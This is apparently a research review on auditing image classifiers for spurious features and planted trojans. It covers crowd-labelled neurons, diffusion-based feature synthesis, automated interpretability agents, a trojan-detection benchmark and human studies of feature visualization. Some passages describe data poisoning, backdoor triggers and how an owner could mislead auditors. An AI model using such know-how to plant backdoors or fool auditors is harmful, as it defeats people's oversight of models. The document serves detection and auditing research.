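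When they looked for spurious features, however, Wong and colleagues used only natural images. They chose 1,000 pairs of classes that shared a feature and showed workers the three photographs from each class that activated it most. Using two classes narrows the possibilities, because photographs of ballplayers have many things in common with each other but fewer with photographs from another class. The workers described the common pattern and judged whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. They identified a pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer than with the original, but judged a smaller share of the patterns to be spurious.

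Wong and colleagues checked some of the answers by editing photographs. Adding a chain-link fence made the sparse network predict "ballplayer", and adding water made it predict "snorkel". The original network's prediction changed in only some cases. An auditor of the original network would therefore have to repeat the test on it, since refitting the final layer produces a different classifier.

### Salient ImageNet

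Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, asked crowd workers to judge individual neurons in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each of 232 classes, they selected the five neurons with the largest value of

w_i × (average activation of neuron i over training images that the network assigns to the class)

Casper and colleagues used almost the same product to choose inner neurons in the trojan benchmark, but they averaged it over validation images in general. Averaging within the class is more likely to select a neuron that responds to something rare outside that class.

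For each neuron, workers saw the five photographs that activated it most, heatmaps showing where it responded, and versions of the photographs altered to increase its activation, which Singla and Feizi call feature attacks. The feature attacks were mainly useful when a heatmap covered two things. In one photograph, it covered both a cougar and some wires, and the feature attack amplified the wires.

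Workers judged 160 of the 1,160 neurons spurious by majority vote, and these affected 93 of the 232 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were spurious. The rate may not hold for ImageNet as a whole, because Singla and Feizi deliberately included the classes with the highest and lowest accuracy. They found more spurious features among the fourth- and fifth-ranked neurons than among the top three, so inspecting only five per class probably misses many.

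They then checked whether judgements based on five photographs held for a larger set. For each spurious neuron, they took the 65 photographs of the class that activated it most, and asked workers to compare the heatmaps for those with the highest and lowest activations in that group. For 152 of the 160 neurons, most workers said both sets showed the same thing. This confirms that the labels are consistent across photographs, but not that ordinary classifiers rely on the features.

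Singla and Feizi added random noise to the highlighted regions and measured how much accuracy a standard ResNet-50 lost. The network recognized 95.4% of their photographs of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, reduced accuracy by more than 41 percentage points, while noise on a region of the bird itself reduced it by less than 5. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some part of the object.

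The network could fail by missing a drake that has no clear water around it, or by labeling water "drake" when there is no duck. The noise test cannot detect the second kind of failure.

### Features that trigger a class on their own

In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues looked for this second kind of failure. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to produce the class label when the object is absent. For example, the networks they tested label pictures of hummingbird feeders "hummingbird" even when no bird is there.

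They divided each class's logit into parts. For an image x, let ψ(x) be the list of penultimate activations, each multiplied by its weight for the class, so that the logit is the sum of ψ(x) plus a constant. Principal component analysis finds the directions v_1, v_2 and so on along which ψ varies most among the class's training images. With ψ̄ as the average over those images, the contribution of direction l is

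α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × (v_l · (ψ(x) − ψ̄))

and the logit is the sum of all the α_l(x) plus a constant. One direction for "hummingbird" turned out to correspond to feeders, which are visible in about 15% of the class's training photographs.

For each direction, Neuhaus and colleagues started with a plain grey image and changed it to maximize α_l, with a limit on the total change. This avoids a problem with maximizing the whole logit, which can bring out the bird instead of a feeder because both raise the logit. They again needed an adversarially trained network, because a standard one would have produced noise.

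Photographs of feeders with hummingbirds cannot show whether the feeder alone is enough for the network to predict "hummingbird". But if a synthesized image shows a feeder and no bird, and the network confidently labels it "hummingbird", the feeder is probably a harmful feature. Neuhaus and colleagues say that the training photographs would in principle be enough to identify a spurious feature, and that the synthesized image is mainly useful for judging how harmful the feature is.

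A researcher reviewed ten directions per class, chosen for the network's confidence in the synthesized images. Each came with heatmaps and the five training photographs that scored highest on it. A direction counted as a spurious feature if an object unrelated to the class dominated the synthesized image, appeared in all five photographs and was where most of the heatmap fell. Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person removed doubtful cases, 322 features in 233 classes remained.

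A version of Singla and Feizi's approach that covered all of ImageNet found 630 features in 357 classes, but it used looser criteria, which did not require a feature to appear in a synthesized image. It also missed the bird feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues attribute such misses to the use of single neurons, because several neurons often respond to similar photographs, whereas principal component analysis produces directions that must differ from one another.

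### Checking the features on real photographs

To verify the features, Neuhaus and colleagues ranked the nine million photographs in OpenImages, a public collection, by α_l and searched the top-ranked ones for photographs without the object. They found graffiti that four different networks labelled "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves that all four labelled "koala". They also found bees on a feeder, which the networks labelled "hummingbird" although ImageNet has a class for bees. Three of the four networks had ordinary training, so these features are not specific to the adversarially trained one.

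They then built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 such photographs for each of 100 features. They kept only photographs that two people confirmed showed the feature without the object and that at least two of the four networks mislabeled. The test shows that the feature alone can be enough to cause a mistake, but not how often it does, because they left out photographs that most of the networks got right.

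The table gives results for some of the networks tested. The AUC, averaged over the 100 spurious features, measures how well a network's score for a class such as "hummingbird" separates photographs of hummingbirds from photographs of feeders without the birds. A network that did not rely on the spurious features would have an AUC close to 1.

| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | AUC | AUC after repair |
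|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet first | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B (a vision transformer) | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ViT-B (a vision transformer) | Larger ImageNet first | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |

The larger ImageNet has about 21,000 classes, including bird feeders and eucalyptus. Pretraining on it helped both designs considerably, as one would expect if the problem lies in the data, but did not remove the dependence. The ResNet-50's low score is partly due to selection, because it was one of the four networks used to choose the photographs. Another adversarially trained ResNet-50, not used to choose them, scored 0.651.

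The repair in the last column needs no retraining. Whenever a spurious direction adds to the logit, the program subtracts its contribution:

new logit = logit − Σ max(α_l(x), 0)

where the sum covers the class's spurious directions. For other networks, Neuhaus and colleagues first find the matching directions from the training images. The repair cost the ResNet-50 0.6 points of accuracy and the others almost nothing. It also shows that what the labellers identified really affects the output, although the gains for the better networks are small.

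### Realistic images from a diffusion model

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) synthesizes images that look like photographs, even for networks without adversarial training. It uses Stable Diffusion, a public model that turns random noise and a text prompt into a picture. The method keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the starting noise and the numerical form of the prompt to maximize a chosen quantity in the classifier. Gradients from the classifier guide the diffusion process throughout, unlike in FEUD's redrawing step in the 2024 trojan competition.

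The method can start from a real photograph and raise or lower the activation of one neuron. For "fiddler crab", raising a neuron that earlier work had marked as spurious added sand around the crab, and lowering it removed the sand. The crab hardly changed, but the network's confidence in the label changed greatly. For comparison, Augustin and colleagues made feature attacks on the same neurons. These attacks raised the activation further but produced mostly artificial patterns. They also usually lowered the network's confidence in the class the spurious feature was supposed to support, so a higher activation evidently does not give a better picture of what the neuron contributes.

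The researchers also tested harmful features by adding them to photographs of other objects. When they maximized one of the directions for "great white shark" in a photograph of a fireboat, the surface of the water changed. The network then labelled the image "great white shark", although the boat was still visible and no part of a shark had appeared. This is stronger evidence than an image made from plain grey, because the feature has to outweigh a real object from another class.

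Most of these experiments examine features that others had already found. To look for new failures, Augustin and colleagues compared two classifiers, f and g, and searched for an image that maximizes

p_f(target class) − p_g(target class)

Ordinary features of a class raise the probability that both networks assign to it, so searching for a large difference favours features that only one network associates with the class. The two networks were a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet and CLIP, which classified each image by comparing it with the class names. In the images the search produced, CLIP labelled waffles as "waffle iron", a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon", the words "space bar" against a background of outer space as "space bar", and stone bridges as "steel arch bridge".

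Augustin and colleagues found real images online that caused the same errors. In ImageNet's validation set, CLIP labelled 14% of the viaducts "steel arch bridge". These mistakes come from the wording of the class names, so a search limited to objects that appeared together in training could have missed them. *DiG-IN* gives examples of such failures but no count for ImageNet as a whole, so it is unclear how often the search finds something new.

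### Agents that run their own experiments

In all of these studies, a person decides what an image shows and which test to run next. Recent systems leave both decisions to a language model that can also interpret images. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, which writes short programs to experiment on a vision model. It can retrieve the photographs that most activate a neuron, generate new images from text descriptions, and edit existing ones. For example, if a neuron responds to dogs on beaches, MAIA can replace the beach with snow and measure the activation again.

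Unlike gradient ascent, MAIA makes images to test a hypothesis it has already formed. This makes the images easy to interpret, but the agent has to propose the right feature and put it into words. Rott Shaham and colleagues found its descriptions of neurons comparable to those of human experts. They also used it to find and remove spurious features in a ResNet-18 trained on artificial pictures of four dog breeds. The experiments in *AnyBottle* (2026) still use this approach, giving a MAIA agent up to 25 rounds to label a single visual concept.

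*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) added a step in which the agent tests its own conclusion. For example, if the agent concludes that a model recognizes teddy bears by their educational settings, a separate language model writes prompts for teddy bears inside and outside such settings, and an image generator creates the pictures. If the tested model's scores for the two groups are too close, the agent examines the exceptions and starts again. In this example, it noticed that the highest scores went to bears that a child was playing with. The agent usually stops after two to four rounds.

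To measure success, Li and colleagues built 130 models with known dependencies of 18 types, such as a bird detector that relies on beaches. In each model, one existing network detects the object, and another checks for the attribute and lowers the score if it is missing. This lets the experimenters set the strength of the dependence exactly, but no model learned it from data. Each dependence can also be described in a short phrase, which suits an agent that works with words.

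The agent's descriptions predicted the models' scores on new images better than MAIA's did, and better than the best of ten MAIA runs. When the dependence was strong, a language model that compared the descriptions with the true dependence picked the new agent's in 59% to 62% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference. The agent did worse on unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that gives images of men higher scores. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's prior assumptions interfered.

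Ten other models depended on two attributes. In five of them, both had to be present, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach, and the agent found both attributes in four. In the other five, either attribute was enough, and the agent found both in only one, probably because it stopped once it had a description that worked. MAIA never found both. These samples are very small, but the second result is discouraging for finding trojans, because a network that labels both cicadas and forks "cicada" also responds to either of two features.

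The benchmark also leaves out harmful features as Neuhaus and colleagues define them. Its models always give a low score when the object is absent, and the agent's final check uses only images that are supposed to contain the object. The agent can discover that a network recognizes hummingbirds less reliably away from feeders, but it was not tested on discovering that a feeder alone is enough to make a network predict a hummingbird.

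Li and colleagues also ran the agent on two widely used models. It reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognize teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognize scientists. In YOLOv8, an object detector studied in the context of autonomous driving, it found that pedestrians score higher when there is a crosswalk. Scores on generated images fit these descriptions. Testing the detector on photographs of pedestrians on roads without a crosswalk would show whether it misses people there or only gives them a somewhat lower score.

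## What the tests give the auditor that a real audit does not

The trojan surveys and the competition both relied on information that a real auditor lacks. Casper and colleagues ran every method on a class they knew to be a trojan's target. For the four trojans that depend on a source class, they also gave photographs of that class to every method that could use them. Even in the competition's secret challenge, the organizers published the four target classes. Someone who receives an unfamiliar network doesn't know which of its 1,000 classes to examine, or whether any of them has a flaw.

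### Searching a thousand classes

Examining every class would take a lot of computing but a reasonable amount of human time. At the benchmark's rate of 100 visualizations per class, each method would produce 100,000 images, and the auditor would look at the best 10,000. Neuhaus and colleagues needed only about 13 hours to label spurious features across all of ImageNet.

False alarms are a bigger worry. The benchmark's network has 16 trojans, counting the secret ones, so 984 of its 1,000 classes are not targets. If an auditor recognizes the trigger for half of the 16 target classes and sees something suspicious in 5% of the others, the auditor has 8 correct leads and about 49 false ones. Pasting each suspected object into photographs would show fairly quickly which leads are correct, and a few of the 49 might be real flaws that nobody planted.

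The 5% is a guess, though. Every scored question in the surveys concerned a class with a trojan, so the results don't show how often people see a trigger in images for a clean class. Casper and colleagues could have measured this by including some clean classes and offering "nothing unusual" as an answer.

Trojans that need a source class are much harder to search for, because 1,000 classes form 999,000 ordered pairs. SNAFUE's large search covered only 5,000 of these, pairing each class with the five that the network most often confused with it. That is a sensible way to look for natural confusions, but the trojans pair classes at random, so a target has only about a 0.5% chance of being among the five. The same search would probably have missed all four of these trojans. An auditor may sometimes manage without the source class. Target CPPN revealed the green star without a wallet in the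 image, but it failed on the strawberry.

An auditor could narrow the search by first running an automatic detector such as Neural Cleanse, then visualizing only the classes it flags. This should help most with patches and least with triggers such as forks, which have no fixed pixel pattern for the method to reconstruct.

### Eight answers and untrained participants

The survey also listed the right answer among eight options, so a vague image helped participants more than it would help an auditor with no list. But the survey was harder than an audit in one way, because nobody told the participants how the tools worked.

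Casper gave Filan an example of how this may have lowered the survey scores. The fine-tuned generator's images for the fork trojan had something like a pile of spaghetti in the middle and grey stripes behind it. Participants chose "bowl". Casper thought he would have chosen "fork", because he knows that stripes often activate feature detectors strongly and these resembled the tines of a fork, though he admitted he might be speculating. He had also shown a few patch trojans to colleagues, who usually got about two out of four right. He concluded that the survey scores are "a probable floor" on what people can do with these tools.

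That may be true of the survey task, but the scores aren't a lower bound for an audit, because an expert without the eight answers could do better or worse than an untrained person who has them. Most guesses at the secret triggers in the competition were right, which suggests that expertise can make up for the missing list, at least for natural features. However, entrants could test their guesses on the network before submitting them.

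### Are trojans stronger than natural flaws?

Casper and colleagues warn that finding trojans may be much easier than real debugging because a trojan tends to be an unusually strong association. They cite *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), which defines a feature's strength by how much a network learns from one more example of it.

Let φ be a feature that an image either has or lacks, such as a red square in the corner. Khaddaj and colleagues consider many networks trained on random parts of a dataset. They define g_φ(k) as the average output on images with the feature when exactly k other images with the feature were in the training set. The output here is the margin by which a network favours the label that the dataset gives the image, which for a poisoned image is the false one. The strength is then

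s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k)

The tests are based on the assumption that a trojan's trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in equally many training images. The reasoning is that a network trained on no poisoned examples should rarely produce the false label, while one trained on all of them usually does, so the output for that label must rise steeply at some point as poisoned examples are added.

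Khaddaj and colleagues checked the assumption on CIFAR-10. They trained 100,000 small networks for each of eight kinds of poisoning and estimated how much the poisoned examples affected the output on every training image. In seven cases, this effect separated poisoned images from clean ones with an AUC of at least 0.97. In the other case, the AUC was 0.61, because training sets made from half of the dataset already contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference. With smaller training sets, the AUC rose to 0.99.

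This supports Casper and colleagues' warning less than it may seem to. The check compares poisoned images with clean ones and doesn't measure the strength of any particular spurious feature. Strength in this sense also differs from how reliably a trigger works. In the exceptional case, the trojan worked very well although its measured strength was close to zero.

Khaddaj and colleagues mainly argue that, without further assumptions, nobody can distinguish a trojan's trigger from an ordinary feature of the data. In one ImageNet experiment, they pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained network tended to label other images "cat" when they contained a hat. They also describe a trigger that works without any poisoning. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball".

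The benchmark's natural feature trojans, at least, do not seem unusually strong. They changed the label of 37% of images on average. The patches that Carter and colleagues devised from activation atlases, such as the baseball on the whale, worked on about two in five, although they had picked those patches as promising. Casper told Filan that he considered the natural feature results the most relevant to practical debugging, and the best methods did well on these trojans.

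Still, a fork in the "cicada" class is probably easier to find than a typical spurious feature, for reasons other than strength. Forks probably appeared in about 40% of the training images labelled "cicada", and feeders in about 15% of those labelled "hummingbird". The relabelled photographs also presumably contained no cicadas, so the network had to learn that a fork was enough, whereas photographs of feeders labelled "hummingbird" normally show a hummingbird too. Finally, a fork looks out of place in an image made for "cicada", but an auditor could easily see a feeder next to a hummingbird and not suspect a flaw.

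Natural flaws may also be harder to repair. *EX-RAY* (2021), which introduced the method for filtering out natural features in trojan detection, reports that planted backdoors are easier to mitigate than natural ones.

### A clean network for comparison

Some of the most successful methods, including both competition entries that found all four secret triggers, compare the suspect network with a clean one. Denain and Steinhardt used twelve clean networks. A customer who has outsourced the training has no clean network and may not have the means to train one.

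This is a serious problem for a company that has a classifier for its own products, or a hospital with its own X-rays. It is not much of a problem for ImageNet, because anyone can download a pretrained classifier. The auditor could instead use methods that need only the suspect network, such as target CPPN and the adversarial patch.

Even a good reference model helps mainly with trojans. Two networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same spurious features. Neuhaus and colleagues, for example, found that four networks all labelled eucalyptus leaves "koala". A method that looks for differences from a clean network would therefore discard the eucalyptus feature along with legitimate ones, such as the koala's ears. To find a dataset's biases, the auditor needs a reference model trained on different data, but many of the differences will then be unrelated to flaws. Augustin and colleagues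 compared a ConvNeXt with CLIP in this way and found striking errors, but they didn't report how many of the differences were uninteresting.

### What a pass or a failure means

The benchmark covers only one network, although using more is feasible. *What Do You See?* (2020) reports a test of seven attribution methods on 36 trojaned ImageNet models of three designs, with triggers that varied in colour, shape, texture, size and position. But that test scored the methods with formulas, which costs far less than repeating a survey of 1,000 people for 36 networks.

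In a footnote to their report on the competition, Casper and colleagues call the benchmark "a basic sanity check" and accept that not all real bugs resemble trojans. They don't claim to have simulated an audit. Casper told Filan that trojans were convenient because the experimenter can make the trigger almost anything, and that finding them was close to debugging tasks people care about.

In the benchmark paper, Casper and colleagues add that it is unclear whether failure is strong evidence against a tool. This is hard to reconcile with using the benchmark as a sanity check. If trojans are easier to find than real flaws, a tool that can't find them should be even less useful in practice.

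A tool that misses particular trojans deserves more leniency than one that misses nearly all of them. Every method in the benchmark missed some triggers that another revealed, and no featured competition entry matched or beat another on every trojan. When a tool reveals almost nothing, the fault may still lie in its settings or software, as with the grey squares from the Fourier code. The tool may also be good at something else. TABOR, for example, can detect that a network has a patch trojan without producing a recognizable picture.

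A tool that passes these tests may still fail in a real audit, because nobody designed these trojans to resist the tools. A model's owner can make feature visualizations misleading, so they are weak evidence when the owner may be trying to deceive the auditor.

Casper told Filan in 2023 that it was too early to give up on synthesis because researchers had hardly begun to benchmark it. But he also suggested that the generators used in the best-performing methods, which are trained on photographs, might not be much better at revealing flaws than the photographs themselves.

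### Synthesized images against photographs

Several experiments have compared what people learn from synthesized images and from photographs, though none of them used trojans. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, studied channels of GoogLeNet. They showed each participant reference images that activated a channel strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would activate the channel more. The reference images were either photographs or images synthesized with the standard feature visualization method.

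Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, gave participants a harder task. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. This tests the claim in *Feature Visualization* that optimized images isolate the causes of a response.

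The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reference images | New photographs, 10 people | New photographs, 23 people | Covered photographs, 50 people per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 92 | 91 | 67 |
| Synthesized images | 82 | 72 | 67 |
| None | Close to 50 | Not tested | 60 |

People clearly learned something from synthesized images in the first task, but they learned more from photographs and answered 3.7 seconds faster with them. In the second task, synthesized images were no better than photographs, and neither helped much. A person with no reference images would have been right 63% of the time by always choosing the copy that left the main object visible.

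Expertise made little difference. Borowski and colleagues found no significant gap between lay people and participants who knew about convolutional networks. In the covering task, the two lead researchers scored 69% with synthesized images, two points above the crowd workers. These results count somewhat against Casper's view that the trojan survey gives a lower bound, although predicting a channel's activation is a different skill from naming a trigger.

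Photographs had an advantage in these experiments that they would not have in every audit, because the questions were about ImageNet photographs and seeing similar ones was good preparation. A patch trojan's trigger is absent from ordinary photographs, so no selection of them will show it. Consistent with this, SNAFUE, which shows people real photographs, nearly matched the perturbed generator on the benchmark's natural feature trojans but did much worse on patches.

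Borowski and colleagues also tested only one synthesis method. It is closely related to the Fourier versions that did badly in the benchmark, so their results may not apply to methods that use an image generator.

### Larger and newer models

The benchmark's ResNet-50 dates from 2015, and an auditor today is likely to face something larger. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task with new photographs on nine models, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers picked about 84 units (mostly channels) at random from each model and collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

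No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the ConvNeXt and the vision transformers were somewhat harder. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% on every model. The researchers made no synthesized images for the vision transformers. On the models for which they did, these images helped less than the photographs.

Adversarial training considerably improved the scores for synthesized images. Much of the work on natural spurious features, including Neuhaus and colleagues' search, used adversarially trained networks to synthesize its images, but an auditor has to work with the network provided, which may not have been trained that way.

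The scores also depended on using extreme examples. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the test on two of the models, including an ordinary ResNet-50, with photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy with synthesized references fell almost to chance. So people who can tell what activates a unit most may still be unable to predict how it responds to more ordinary photographs.

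Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that this kind of test can inflate scores. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60% for a ResNet-50 and 53% for a vision transformer, probably by ruling out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating references. In the 2023 study, the ResNet-50 had scored 83% and the transformer 80%. The transformer therefore did better relative to these baselines, scoring 27 points above its own while the ResNet-50 scored 23 above. The trojan surveys have no such control.

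Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks without answer options. In one, participants clicked where they expected a feature to appear in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in their own words, and CLIP measured how well the description matched the relevant parts of the photographs. The features came from sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to express a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large set. Using these features should avoid units that respond to several unrelated things.

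The study covered six vision transformers and 377 participants. Two of the models were trained on labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which are trained on images alone or on images with captions and used as a basis for many applications. In the table, random clicking would score 50, and a mismatched description would score about 0.19. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Training | Locating the feature | Describing it | Confidence |
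|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71 | 0.259 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 80 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 |

Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are consistently less interpretable than the older supervised ones. The gap is clear for DINOv2 and SigLIP, but on the locating task DINOv3 and CLIP almost matched the smaller supervised model. Unlike accuracy on ImageNet, the concentration of a feature's activity in one part of the image did predict the scores, though six models are few for such a comparison.

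Participants saw a synthesized image, nine photographs and heatmaps together, so the study doesn't show what the synthesized image contributed. The most worrying result for an auditor may be that people were most confident about DINOv2's features, which they were worst at locating.
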